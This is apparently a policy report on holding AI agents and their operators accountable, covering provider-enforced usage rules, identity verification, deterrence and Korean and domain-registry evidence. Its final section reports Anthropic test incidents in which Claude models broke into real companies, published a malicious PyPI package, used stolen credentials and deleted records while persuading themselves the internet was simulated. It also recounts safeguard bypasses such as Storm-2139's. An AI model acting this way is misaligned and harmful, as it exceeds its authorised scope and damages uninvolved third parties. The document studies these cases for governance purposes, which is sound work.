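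A credential is most useful when the agent needs the other side's permission. Matplotlib could refuse all code from agents that don't name a responsible person. Under that rule, MJ Rathbun's operator would have had to register or stay away. The agent published its attack on its own blog, which matplotlib doesn't control, but readers could have connected the blog to the agent's code submission because it used the same name in both places.

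A rule that agents must identify themselves would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from getting into Hugging Face's systems, because they used other people's credentials and exploited flaws in its software. If agent credentials become common, thieves will presumably steal those too, and the first name an investigator finds may then belong to another victim.

### Agents without a provider

An operator can also run an open-weight model on a computer at home. No provider receives the prompts, so no provider has a log to search. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their method. They include open-weight models that people reach through a hosting service such as OpenRouter or Fireworks AI, because those services have accounts and can keep logs.

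Hugging Face relied on this kind of privacy itself. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, their safeguards blocked its requests because the text was full of real attack commands. It switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, and saw it as a benefit that none of the stolen credentials left its systems. An attacker who ran a model this way would have the same privacy. Shambaugh likewise warned that the large AI companies' controls don't affect open models on personal computers, which were already widespread.

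Chocron and colleagues reply that even malicious operators often choose a provider's models because they are stronger and need no expensive hardware. They cite one person who used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. This is a reasonable point about what attackers have done so far, but an attacker who cares more about staying hidden than about having the best model can settle for a weaker one. Tracing is meant to deter people who think this way.

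Credentials have an advantage here because a website can require one no matter where the model runs. An agent on a home computer would have to identify itself or be refused access, just like an agent that uses Claude. But credentials only help when the website requires them and the agent doesn't bypass the check.

When no provider finds a match, the investigator can't be sure why. The agent may have run on a home computer, or used a provider that nobody asked or that kept no logs. The strict rule may also have missed the match, as it does in 21 percent of marked conversations. The police would then have to rely on payment records, rented servers and the operator's own mistakes, as they do with human hackers.

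## Which limits on autonomous use a provider can enforce

A provider can enforce some of its rules without waiting for a victim to complain. If Anthropic allows an organization 75 approved users and the organization adds a 76th, Anthropic can detect the extra user by counting. The argument that providers see too little to enforce limits is strongest for rules that depend on facts outside the model calls, such as whether a server's owner agreed to a test.

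### Eight rules and the evidence for a breach

The rules in this table come from the trusted-access programs that Anthropic and OpenAI run for cybersecurity customers. OpenAI's rules are from its program's published terms.

| Rule | Fact that would show a breach | Does the provider have it? |
|---|---|---|
| At most 75 users with Red Team Access, or 25 with Specialized Access (Anthropic) | The number of users with access | Yes, Anthropic counts them |
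| For Defense Access, keys that expire within seven days (Anthropic, until December 15, 2026) | A key's expiry date | Yes, Anthropic issues the keys |
| No denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system to knock it offline (Anthropic) | A request for help with such an attack | Usually, though a customer can disguise the request |
| Own personnel only (OpenAI) | Who is giving the instructions, and whether they work for the customer | Partly, since OpenAI knows which approved login or key sent the request |
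| No live targets without authorization (OpenAI) | Whether the target's owner agreed | No, at most the target's name or address |
| Advance authorization of each test by someone with authority over the systems (Anthropic, for in-house and government red teams) | The approval and its date | No, unless Anthropic asks for them |
| Outbound network controls (Anthropic, Red Team Access) | The customer's network settings, or a connection they should have blocked | Not the settings, though an agent's results may reveal a connection |
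| Devices that the organization controls (Anthropic, Red Team Access) | Who owns and manages each machine | Not from the model calls |

Anthropic enforces the first two rules with software. In Claude Console, the website where customers manage their programs' access to Claude, an administrator assigns the looser safeguards to a *workspace*, a separate area with its own members and keys. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, the safeguards change only for requests from workspaces that meet the requirements. If an organization exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the looser safeguards until it removes enough people. Administrators count towards the limit, so the organization can't avoid it by making everyone an administrator.

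Software can enforce a 75-user limit without anyone at Anthropic judging whether the customer has a good reason to add a 76th. But the software counts accounts, so 200 employees could presumably give instructions to one agent running on a single workspace's credentials. Similarly, a key's expiry date doesn't show who is using the key.

OpenAI approves a customer's organization ID, its keys and the IDs of particular users, so it can reject requests that come from anywhere else. But a contractor or a client might be using an approved login, or giving instructions to a program that uses an approved key.

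A ban on denial-of-service attacks is easier to enforce if it has no exception for authorized tests. Anthropic prohibits these attacks in every tier and lists no such exception, so its software can judge a request without knowing who owns the target. OpenAI's policy also prohibits denial-of-service activity but allows authorized security testing, so OpenAI would have to know whether the owner agreed to apply the exception correctly. However, Anthropic's rule may also stop a company from finding out whether its own website could survive an attack.

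For the last four rules in the table, the provider mostly relies on what the customer says. A missing approval in Anthropic's logs would not prove that a test was unapproved, because honest customers may approve their tests by email. If an agent reports that it downloaded a file from an outside address, that shows the network controls didn't block the download, but Anthropic would still need to know which addresses the customer meant to allow.

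Software can enforce rules about the account and, less reliably, rules about what a request contains. Somebody has to audit the customer to check rules about permission, purpose and human review. The opposing argument is right about the rules that require an audit, which include most of the rules about how an agent behaves.

### Replacing a hidden fact with a visible one

A provider can sometimes avoid relying on a customer's promise by choosing a rule it can check. Organizations with Defense Access attest that they replace their keys every seven days, and Anthropic's console enforces this by rejecting keys that last longer. As an alternative to keys, Anthropic recommends having a program prove its identity through the customer's own login service and receive a temporary credential.

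None of the eight rules limits how long an agent may run without supervision. A provider could try to do so by counting requests. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that a person sends dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, while an autonomous coding agent can make thousands of requests. A cap of 1,000 requests a day would therefore stop many agents from working through the night.

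Current limits are much higher than that. According to Ansari, whose vendor documents date from May 2026, Anthropic's lowest tier for programs allowed 50 requests a minute, or 72,000 a day. A lower cap would also be a poor substitute for a rule about supervision. An engineer who approves every command might use up 1,000 requests in a morning, while an unattended agent making one request every two minutes would need only 720 a day.

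The provider could also run the agent's commands on its own machines and set the network limits itself, instead of relying on the customer to attest to them. Ansari found that OpenAI had the clearest product of this kind, while Anthropic, Google and AWS mostly gave customers guidance on building their own. But a penetration tester's agent often has to work inside a client's network, and the client may not want to open that network to a machine run by OpenAI.

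### Anthropic's restrictions on OpenClaw

In early 2026, Anthropic restricted scaffolds directly. It sells Claude in two main ways. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, then $20 to $200 for an individual, while customers who connect their own programs through its *API*, or programming interface, pay per token. Some subscribers had found they could run outside agent software on the flat fee, including OpenClaw, which had run the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, and OpenCode, a programming agent.

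VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* reports that OpenCode used subscribers' logins and labeled its requests as coming from Anthropic's own Claude Code. On January 9, Anthropic began rejecting such requests. The blog post *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* records the resulting error message, which stated that the user's login was "only authorized for use with Claude Code".

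Anthropic was detecting a mismatch between the login and the software using it. VentureBeat's report doesn't explain how Anthropic recognized the imitations. The change also caused Anthropic's abuse filters to ban some users automatically. Anthropic called these bans an error and began to reverse them.

Anthropic widened the restriction in April. In *Tell HN*, the Hacker News user firloop posted Anthropic's email to subscribers. From April 4, subscriptions would no longer cover outside scaffolds, starting with OpenClaw. Subscribers could still run OpenClaw with their Claude accounts if they paid separately for the usage. Anthropic said these tools put "an outsized strain on our systems" and that it had to prioritize customers of its core products.

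Subscribers could get around the restriction by running OpenClaw through Claude Code itself, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026). The detection system also flagged some users by mistake. MindStudio, which sells agent software, reported a fault triggered by the names OpenClaw and Hermes, another scaffold, in the notes programmers attach to code changes. An Anthropic employee called it a bug in the detection of outside scaffolds and promised the affected users a refund and a month's credit.

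In May, Anthropic announced that outside scaffolds would draw on a separate monthly credit starting June 15, but it paused the plan before it took effect. The Decoder thought the likely reasons were a possible price war with OpenAI and Anthropic's plan to go public. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, updated in October, confirms that third-party apps still draw on subscribers' ordinary limits. However, Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* still forbids outside developers from offering Claude logins in their own apps or routing their users' requests through subscriptions, so the position is not entirely clear.

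The motive was almost certainly cost and capacity. In January, an Anthropic employee said that outside scaffolds caused bugs and patterns of use the company couldn't diagnose. By April, the company cited capacity. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) reported that some subscribers were using hundreds or even thousands of dollars' worth of tokens beyond what they paid. Anthropic's own tools save computing power by reusing text the model has already processed, which outside tools often failed to do. OpenClaw's developer, Peter Steinberger, accused Anthropic of copying popular features and then locking out open-source competitors.

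Anthropic probably did not think OpenClaw was too dangerous to run. The best evidence is that a subscriber could keep running the same agent on the same task, with just as little supervision, by paying for the tokens at a higher price.

So a provider can restrict scaffolds, at least roughly, when they depend on something it controls, in this case a cheap login reserved for its own software. The same method would not work on API customers, because they are supposed to write their own programs and Anthropic has no official program to compare theirs with.

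How a provider charges also affects how much it wants to limit autonomous use. An agent that runs all night costs the provider money under a flat fee but brings in revenue when billed by the token. Customers who pay by the token have their own reason to limit their agents. Axios reported in May that ServiceNow and Uber had already spent their AI token budgets for the year.

### Ansari's ratings

Ansari's September 2026 survey covers twenty mechanisms, many more than the cyber programs use. Ansari worked mainly from documents by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS, and graded each mechanism as deployable now, likely within two or three years, in need of five to ten years' research, or speculative. When in doubt, he chose the more cautious grade.

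Fifteen mechanisms were rated deployable now, two near-term, two in need of research, and one speculative. A mechanism counts as deployable if a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. Rate limits, for example, qualify because every surveyed provider has them, whether or not they would stop a determined attacker.

Ansari assigned the grades himself. A second person independently graded seven of the twenty mechanisms, chosen at random, and gave the same grade on five and a grade one step more cautious on the other two. Ansari measures the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.74 when near misses counted as partial agreement and 0.53 when they counted as full disagreement. With only seven mechanisms, neither figure is precise, and Ansari cautions against reading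 too much into the result.

He then judged how well each mechanism would withstand different adversaries. In his scheme, a *deployer* runs a service built on a model, and a *user* sends requests to one. The table shows how many of the twenty mechanisms he considered adequate against each adversary.

| Adversary | Low capability | Medium capability | State-level capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
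| Deployer | 9 | 2 | 0 |

The second person checked only the readiness grades, so these numbers depend on Ansari's judgement alone. Ansari also assumed that regulators would apply the best available version of most mechanisms, so the numbers are somewhat generous.

Ansari considered no mechanism adequate against state-level deployers, mainly because a state can run models on its own computers, where a provider's account checks, filters and suspensions do not reach. That is a serious gap in any plan to govern AI through providers, but it doesn't show what would happen to a state that needs Claude and has to open an account. The Russian and Chinese groups that Anthropic caught were in that position, which makes them closer to Ansari's state-level users, against whom he considered three mechanisms adequate.

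Checking the identity of account holders was adequate against a low-capability deployer but inadequate against a state-level one. All seven enforcement mechanisms, which include access control, rate limits and suspension, were adequate only against a low-capability deployer. The only two mechanisms that remained adequate against a medium-capability deployer rely on cryptography. One of them runs the model inside protected hardware that can prove which software it is running, but providers don't yet offer this to customers through their APIs.

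The other is a signature that the provider attaches to the model's reasoning or its requests to use tools, because the customer's program could alter the conversation before sending it back. When Claude's signed reasoning comes back, Anthropic can check that Claude produced it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro rejects a request if a required signature is missing. But these signatures cover only what the model wrote. If the customer's program reports that a server's owner has given permission, the provider has no signature from the owner to check.

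### What a known customer adds

Verification does not let the provider see a signed contract or a manager's approval. It does make the provider's other powers more useful.

Verifying customers most clearly helps a provider enforce suspensions, because a suspended customer can't easily return under another name if the provider checks new applicants against the people and companies it has removed. This strengthens even simple rules, such as user limits and bans on sharing logins, because a customer who breaks them risks losing an account that is hard to replace.

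A provider that knows its customer can also question them. If its logs show a testing firm's agent probing a clinic's server, it can ask the firm whether the clinic agreed. OpenAI's application form requires applicants to be willing to supply further information before and after approval, and its terms allow it to demand more documents before it lets a customer continue. The firm would have to produce the clinic's agreement, forge one, or admit that it had none. Forgery would be risky because OpenAI could call the clinic to check.

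Regular audits would extend this to cases nobody had reason to suspect. The provider could pick 20 of the firm's tests at random from its own logs and ask to see the written permission for each. If one test in ten lacked permission, the sample would include at least one such test about 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). If only one in a hundred did, the chance would fall to about 18 percent. Audits of this size are good at finding firms that routinely ignore the rule, but much worse at finding an employee who breaks it once.

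An auditor could check human review in a similar way. If a company's records show that a manager approved a command at 2:05 p.m., but the provider's log shows that the agent reported the result at 2:01, somebody added the approval afterwards. The auditor would need both records to detect this. Consistent times would not prove that the manager read the command, and a dishonest company could forge its records more carefully.

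OpenAI's trusted-access terms let it ask for evidence but do not commit it to regular audits. Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rules about permission are difficult to enforce this way because the provider must first see the violation.

### What the EU's code asks of providers

European rules leave providers a good deal of choice over these measures. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives makers of general-purpose AI models a voluntary way to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission notes that the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers with the most advanced models. The lead drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers.

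Signatories to the code promise to adopt safety measures that are appropriate for the model and withstand attempts to defeat them. The code lists eight kinds of measure as examples, including staged access, such as limiting the API to vetted users, and technology for safe "ecosystems" of AI agents, such as ways to identify models, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. A provider could comply without either if its other measures were good enough.

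Signatories must also monitor a model's effects after releasing it. They must consider a list of suggested methods, one of which is collecting information about breaches of the model's use restrictions, but the code doesn't require them to use that one.

The code's recitals, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, call on providers that sign it to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the scaffolds (software that others may build around the model) and the computing power available when the model runs. The stated reason is that both can change how well safeguards work.

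The code's most demanding provision for a provider that relies on vetted access requires signatories to submit a report to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market. The report must describe all their safety measures, explain how those measures meet the code's standard, and set out their limitations. Such a provider should therefore disclose that it takes customers' word on matters such as whether each target is authorized, even though the code's measures on safety and monitoring don't oblige it to audit those customers.

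## Whether being identifiable deters misuse

A provider that can't check whether a target's owner agreed to a test has to hope that its customers are afraid to lie about it. Under the fourth premise, they have reason to be afraid because the penalties for misuse outweigh what they stand to gain. *Deterrence* is restraint that comes from expecting to be caught and punished, so it applies to customers who might misuse an agent on purpose.

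### Multiplying the chances

The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), treated crime as a choice like any other. In Becker's model, people compare what they expect to get from an offence with what they could get by spending their time lawfully, and they allow for the chance and size of a punishment. The model has a single probability, that of being caught and convicted. For AI agents it helps to split this into three, because different measures affect each part:

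expected penalty = detection × attribution × sanction × loss

Detection is the chance that somebody notices the misuse. Attribution is the chance that somebody then traces it to the customer, meaning the real person or company behind the account. Sanction is the chance that a penalty follows, and loss is how much the penalty harms the customer.

Here is an example with invented figures.

| Situation | Detection | Attribution | Sanction | Loss | Expected penalty |
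|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 5% | 20% | 50% | $1 million | $5,000 |
| Identity verification | 5% | 90% | 50% | $1 million | $22,500 |
| Better monitoring | 25% | 20% | 50% | $1 million | $25,000 |
| Both | 25% | 90% | 50% | $1 million | $112,500 |

A customer who could make $50,000 from misuse would find it worthwhile if the provider took either measure alone, but not if it took both. Verification alone could never raise the expected penalty above $25,000 in this example, because attribution can't exceed 100 percent. Each measure multiplies the effect of the other, so the case for identity checks or monitoring is incomplete unless the provider can both notice misuse and hold somebody responsible for it.

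The balance shifts toward verification when someone offends many times. Suppose a hacker breaks into 100 companies and each break-in has a 5 percent chance of being noticed. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one is noticed is 99.4 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), and better monitoring can hardly raise it. But if the hacker uses the same untraceable account throughout, noticing more break-ins may not reveal who the hacker is. With the other figures unchanged, verification would raise the expected penalty for the whole series from about $99,000 to about $447,000. Monitoring could still stop the hacker after three companies instead of 100.

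### Certainty and severity

The formula treats doubling the chance of a penalty as equivalent to doubling its size, but research on ordinary crime suggests that these have quite different effects. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, reports in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) that the certainty of being caught deters people far more than the punishment does. The publication summarizes a 2013 essay by the criminologist Daniel Nagin.

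*Deterrence* (Nagin, 2013), a companion review for economists, found that studies of increased police presence consistently show a deterrent effect, and that lengthening already long prison sentences has a modest effect at most. Another essay by Nagin with the same title concludes more narrowly that the certainty of apprehension deters crime, as distinct from the severity of the consequences that follow.

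To apprehend someone, the police need to know both that an offence took place and who did it. These findings therefore favour spending on detection and attribution over writing harsher penalties into contracts. They don't show how a provider should divide its effort between detection and attribution, and they mostly concern crimes such as burglary, which happen in places police can patrol.

Deterrence also depends on what potential offenders believe. *Arrested Development*, an article on deterrence policy, points out that a higher risk of arrest deters people only if they notice it. Several studies had looked for a connection between the actual risk of punishment and people's estimates of it, and none had found one.

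Identity checks may have an advantage as a deterrent because customers are aware of them. Someone who has just photographed their passport knows that a company has their name, but a provider can double the accuracy of its monitoring without any customer noticing. Verification may therefore deter people somewhat more than the provider's ability to catch them warrants, at least until they learn how little the provider sees.

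### South Korea's real-name law

South Korea ran something close to a national test of whether identification improves conduct. From July 2007, websites with more than 300,000 visitors a day had to verify commenters' identities by national registration number. People could still post under a nickname, as long as the site could trace it to them. This resembles a provider's identity check, in which the company knows the customer's name but the public doesn't. The penalty for online libel was up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won, then about $20,000.

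In *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho and Kim compared posts on a popular political forum in the 60 days before and after the law took effect. The share of posts containing any of 34 swear words fell from 5.16 percent to 3.71 percent, while over the same period a year earlier it had risen from 5.95 percent to 6.68 percent. On a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names, the share barely changed, from 4.66 percent to 4.71 percent.

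This looks like a meaningful effect, but most large Korean sites already verified people when they signed up, so existing members did not have to do anything new and were as easy to trace in August 2007 as in June. If the law changed their behaviour, it probably did so by reminding them that they could be traced. The fall might also have had other causes, such as a change in the political news.

People who were already swearing do not seem to have changed much. Of 199 users who had sworn on the forum in the month before the law, 32 percent swore again in the month after, compared with 30 percent of 378 similar users a year earlier. The paper is also inconsistent about who improved. Frequent posters seem to have improved in its overall figures, but its analysis of individuals finds a reduction only among people who posted rarely.

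Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, found the opposite. They studied 13,219 comments on 26 news sites during a two-week election campaign in April 2012. The government had announced it would repeal the law, and only five of the sites still verified commenters. On those five sites, 18.1 percent of comments contained abusive words, compared with 11.5 percent on the others. After the researchers matched commenters by how much they wrote and how they logged in, the gap was still 6.1 percentage points.

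Checking people's ID probably did not make them swear more. The sites chose whether to keep verifying, so one or two with angry readers could have produced the difference. Still, if verification had a large calming effect, the worst comments would be unlikely to appear on the sites that used it.

In the same study, people who logged in through a social media account, which let other readers see their profile, were abusive in 10.7 percent of their comments, compared with 17.0 percent for everyone else. These people chose to be visible, so they may have been more polite to begin with. But the result is consistent with what happened at *The Times* of London after it began requiring commenters to display their real names. One Man and His Blog's *The Times tames trolls with the power of naming* (2023) reports that comments flagged as toxic fell 40 percent, from 1,348 a day to 815, with 85 percent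 of commenters using real names. Those figures compare one month with another, so part of the fall may reflect fewer comments rather than better manners.

People may care more about what friends and readers think of them than about whether an authority could trace them. If so, a provider's identity check lacks the stronger influence, because only the provider learns the customer's name.

Other accounts of the Korean law are critical. Poynter (2012) quotes a TechCrunch article saying the Korean regulator found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9 percent. Infopackets' *'Real Name Only' Policy Killed in South Korea* reports that abusive commenters moved to foreign sites, which were exempt. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the law down in August 2012. Lee's *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (2012) reports that the judges thought the law discouraged dissent by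 making people fear punishment.

The Korean evidence is compatible with a modest improvement or with none. It also needs adjusting before it applies to AI agents. Abusive comments are public, so detection is close to certain, and the law mainly affected attribution. Verifying customers also improves attribution, but misuse of agents is much harder to detect, so by the formula the same improvement should deter less. On the other hand, people often swear on impulse, while someone who builds an agent to rob a company has to plan, and may think harder about whether they will be caught.

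### Deterring people and keeping them out

Identity checks can reduce abuse by deterring customers from misuse or by causing the worst customers to leave. A provider may be equally pleased with either result, but the effect on everyone else depends on where the customers who leave go.

Internet domain names offer a closer comparison than newspaper comments, since the people who misuse them usually do it for money. For much of 2007 and 2008, anyone could buy an address ending in .cn for one yuan, about 15 US cents, and spammers bought them in bulk. In December 2009 the Chinese registry began to require paper documents and restricted registration by individuals. Liu, Levchenko and colleagues found in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* that spammers stopped registering .cn addresses almost at once, apparently used up their existing stock over the next six weeks, and then switched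 to .ru addresses. The total volume of spam didn't change.

The lowest reported price of a .cn address also rose to 69 yuan, so the documents may not be the only reason the spammers left. Their departure solved the Chinese registry's problem, but people receiving the spam were no better off.

Denmark's registry reported a more encouraging result. In November 2017, an analysis for DIFO, the organization responsible for .dk addresses, identified 3,075 active web shops as probable scams, 6.73 percent of all .dk shops. DIFO tightened its identity checks, and the number had fallen to 475 by the end of March 2018, according to its *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone*. After DIFO tightened the checks on foreign customers again, about 50 remained.

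DIFO's *More than 3000 suspected scam web shops closed down* explains how this happened. The registry shut down addresses whose owners could not or would not identify themselves. This didn't make the scammers honest, and DIFO's figures don't show how many opened shops elsewhere. Still, if Danish shoppers trust .dk addresses more than others, forcing scammers to use other addresses probably protected some shoppers.

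The registry, now run by Punktum dk, has since combined identity checks with tools that monitor for misuse. In 2025 it contacted 953 owners of misused addresses, and it reports that the abuse then stops or the site soon closes. Some of these owners were presumably hacking victims who were glad to be told. The registry could contact them because it knew who they were and had detected a problem.

For AI providers, this suggests that much of a passport check's effect may come from deterring people before they send any requests. Someone who plans to attack a hospital may decide not to apply for Daybreak. That protects the hospital only if the attacker has no good substitute for OpenAI's models.

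### Lawsuits and arrests

A penalty deters people only if they believe it will be imposed, and past cases are the best evidence that it will be. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes one of the clearest cases. Members of a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 collected login credentials that customers had accidentally exposed and used them to get into AI services, including Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models. They altered the services to get past the safeguards and sold access to people who made sexual images of celebrities.

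In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group depended on. Two months later Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It was preparing to refer the case to the police in several countries.

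Microsoft's lawsuit shows that people who misuse AI services can face legal consequences, but account records could not have directly supplied the defendants' names, because the accounts belonged to the victims. In its amended complaint, Microsoft attributes the identifications to "investigation and discovery". Discovery is the court process for obtaining evidence from others. The complaint links the Iranian defendant to a public code repository under his nickname. Someone in the group's chats joked that he had leaked his own name on two programming sites.

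Microsoft believes the case strongly deterred the group. Some suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, so they were evidently worried. Others published the lawyers' personal details online. We can't tell from either reaction whether anyone stopped misusing AI, and a defendant living in Iran may have little to fear from a court in Virginia.

Police have arrested people for hacking with AI too. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) describes seven suspects accused of taking about 8.2 million items of personal data, along with internal files, from over 90 South Korean organizations. Police said the group used AI tools to hack 60 of its targets. The group allegedly demanded a total of 360 million won from 38 victims. Police said the alleged ringleader had learned to hack while carrying out mock attacks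 for a security company. That work history might have made him a convincing applicant for a trusted-access program.

Investigators of another series of attacks had less information about the attackers. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that attackers breached at least seven financial institutions, exposing the data of at least 68,000 people. Officials suspect that the attackers used the Chinese hacking framework Artex. About a week after the attacks came to light, the authorities had found 33 internet addresses. An internet address identifies a machine, which the attacker may have rented or hacked, not an account with an AI company.

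Public examples of an arrest or lawsuit that began with a provider's own identity records are hard to find, perhaps partly because the programs are new and investigators rarely publish their methods. For now, customers have little evidence for judging whether a passport on file at OpenAI or Anthropic would lead to prosecution. The 50 percent chance of a sanction in the example could be far too high.

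### What different customers stand to lose

A provider can close an account without going to court, so it can impose that penalty on almost anyone it catches. Other penalties depend much more on who the customer is. For example, OpenAI's trusted-access terms require customers to cover what OpenAI has to pay third parties after a misuse. This obligation, called an *indemnity*, has no upper limit and includes reasonable lawyers' fees. Only government bodies that the law forbids from agreeing to it are exempt.

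Suppose a testing firm tells its agent to break into a hospital's computers without permission, and the hospital wins $3 million from OpenAI. The clause would then require the firm to reimburse OpenAI for the $3 million and its legal costs. The clause does not entitle the hospital to anything, so it matters only if the hospital can make OpenAI pay. The hospital might instead sue the firm directly under ordinary law.

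The firm's liability is unlimited on paper, but nobody can collect more than the firm owns. A company with $5 million in assets could lose all of it, while one set up last year with $3,000 can lose only that, and its owner may not have to pay the rest. Identity checks help make the liability enforceable, since OpenAI can't collect from a false name, but they don't increase the amount the firm is able to pay.

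The next table gives invented figures for three kinds of customer, each with a 5 percent chance of detection and a 90 percent chance of attribution.

| Customer | Sanction | Loss | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established firm | 90% | $5 million | $202,500 |
| Lone offender abroad | 5% | $1 million | $2,250 |
| State-backed group | 100% | $10,000 | $450 |

The established firm has assets in a country whose courts work, so it is likely to pay heavily if anyone traces misuse to it.

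For the lone offender, the table is based on the assumption that courts and police abroad rarely act. Such an offender may not need to make much money either. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) reports that a hacker allegedly used agents to breach more than 100 companies' websites at an estimated cost of about $5,000, or less than $50 per company. If verification works against people like this, it will mostly be because they refuse to show a real passport and so never get access.

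The state-backed group loses only its accounts, which cost $10,000 to replace under the table's assumptions. Anthropic has publicly connected groups it caught to the Chinese and Russian states, but a government is unlikely to hand over people who were working for it. It can also issue them genuine passports in false names, which should pass a document check. Better monitoring can interrupt such a group and limit what it steals, but a provider can do almost nothing to deter it.

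The expected penalty for the firm is 90 times that for the lone offender, although the provider is equally likely to catch either. Verification therefore deters misuse most among customers who already had good reasons to avoid it. Verifying them still has some value, since a respectable firm may employ a manager who is tempted to cut corners.

### Switching to an open-weight model

A customer who wants to misuse an agent can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where no provider has their name or a log of the agent's work. This limits how much identity checks can achieve, because a determined customer will leave a provider once the checks make its model too risky to use.

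Suppose someone could make $50,000 from an attack using a provider's model, or $40,000 using a weaker open-weight one. Before the provider verifies its customers, the expected penalty is $5,000 either way, so the attacker expects to net $45,000 with the provider's model and $35,000 with the open-weight one. Verification raises the expected penalty for using the provider's model to $22,500, which cuts the net to $27,500. It doesn't change the penalty for using the open-weight model, so the attacker switches and still expects to net $35,000. Using the open-weight model carries a penalty even without verification because the victim may notice the attack and the police can trace the money.

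If the open-weight model could earn the attacker only $20,000, the attacker would accept verification and stay. How much identity checks restrain attackers therefore depends on how good the alternatives are. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre mentioned "cheap, capable open models" when explaining why AI-assisted attacks had become so cheap, which suggests that some attackers already find these models good enough. If open-weight models keep improving, a patient attacker may eventually get today's hacking ability without an identity check.

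Using a weaker model may also be less of a handicap than it seems, because a provider's ordinary models refuse most advanced hacking requests and an attacker may get more help from a weaker model that doesn't refuse. Hugging Face had this problem as a defender. Commercial models blocked its analysis of a break-in, so it used an open-weight model instead. People who also don't want to run their own hardware can use relays, which offer cheap access under another name.

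The threat of losing access should deter misuse more effectively in trusted-access programs, because what they offer is probably harder to replace with a downloadable model.

When an attacker does switch models, the victim may benefit by facing a somewhat less capable attack, but the original provider can no longer detect it. Anthropic could warn the targets of two espionage campaigns only because the attackers had chosen to use Claude. If stricter identity checks had persuaded those groups to run their own models, Anthropic would have had fewer spies among its customers, but it could not have warned their targets.

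## When the customer is known and means no harm

A penalty cannot deter a customer from something the customer never chose to do. A testing firm may be fully identified, fear a lawsuit and want its agent to stay within the contract, but the agent may still break into the wrong server. For customers like this, the argument from identity depends on the fifth premise, that the customer can restrain the agent.

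AI companies' own agents offer the clearest test of whether knowing the customer constrains the agent. When Anthropic tests Claude, Anthropic is both provider and operator. It knows who is responsible without an identity check, has the full record of what the model wrote, and knows more about the model than any customer does. Even so, Claude broke into other organizations' systems in 2026.

### Anthropic's four incidents

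*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four break-ins, all of which happened during *capture-the-flag* exercises. These exercises measure how well a model can hack. The model receives a fictional scenario and must break into a target machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag.

An outside testing company, Irregular, built the exercises. Every prompt described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. No prompt specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in released versions.

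| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company whose name matched the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
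| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application | Took the internet for a replica, then realized its mistake and stopped |

The Mythos 5 case worried Anthropic most. Claude had found instructions telling the fictional company's programmers to install a package that did not exist on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Claude set out to publish a malicious package under that name. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account and a phone number to get the email address. To buy a number, it tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had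 not blocked.

The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Claude used credentials leaked by that machine to get into the company's database.

Early in the run, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' calendars showed the year 2026.

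*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) described the first three cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had false information about where they were. By September, Anthropic thought this assessment had relied too much on what the models said they believed. Its researchers had restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and edited the evidence the model saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model became more likely to admit that it might do harm, but it mostly continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

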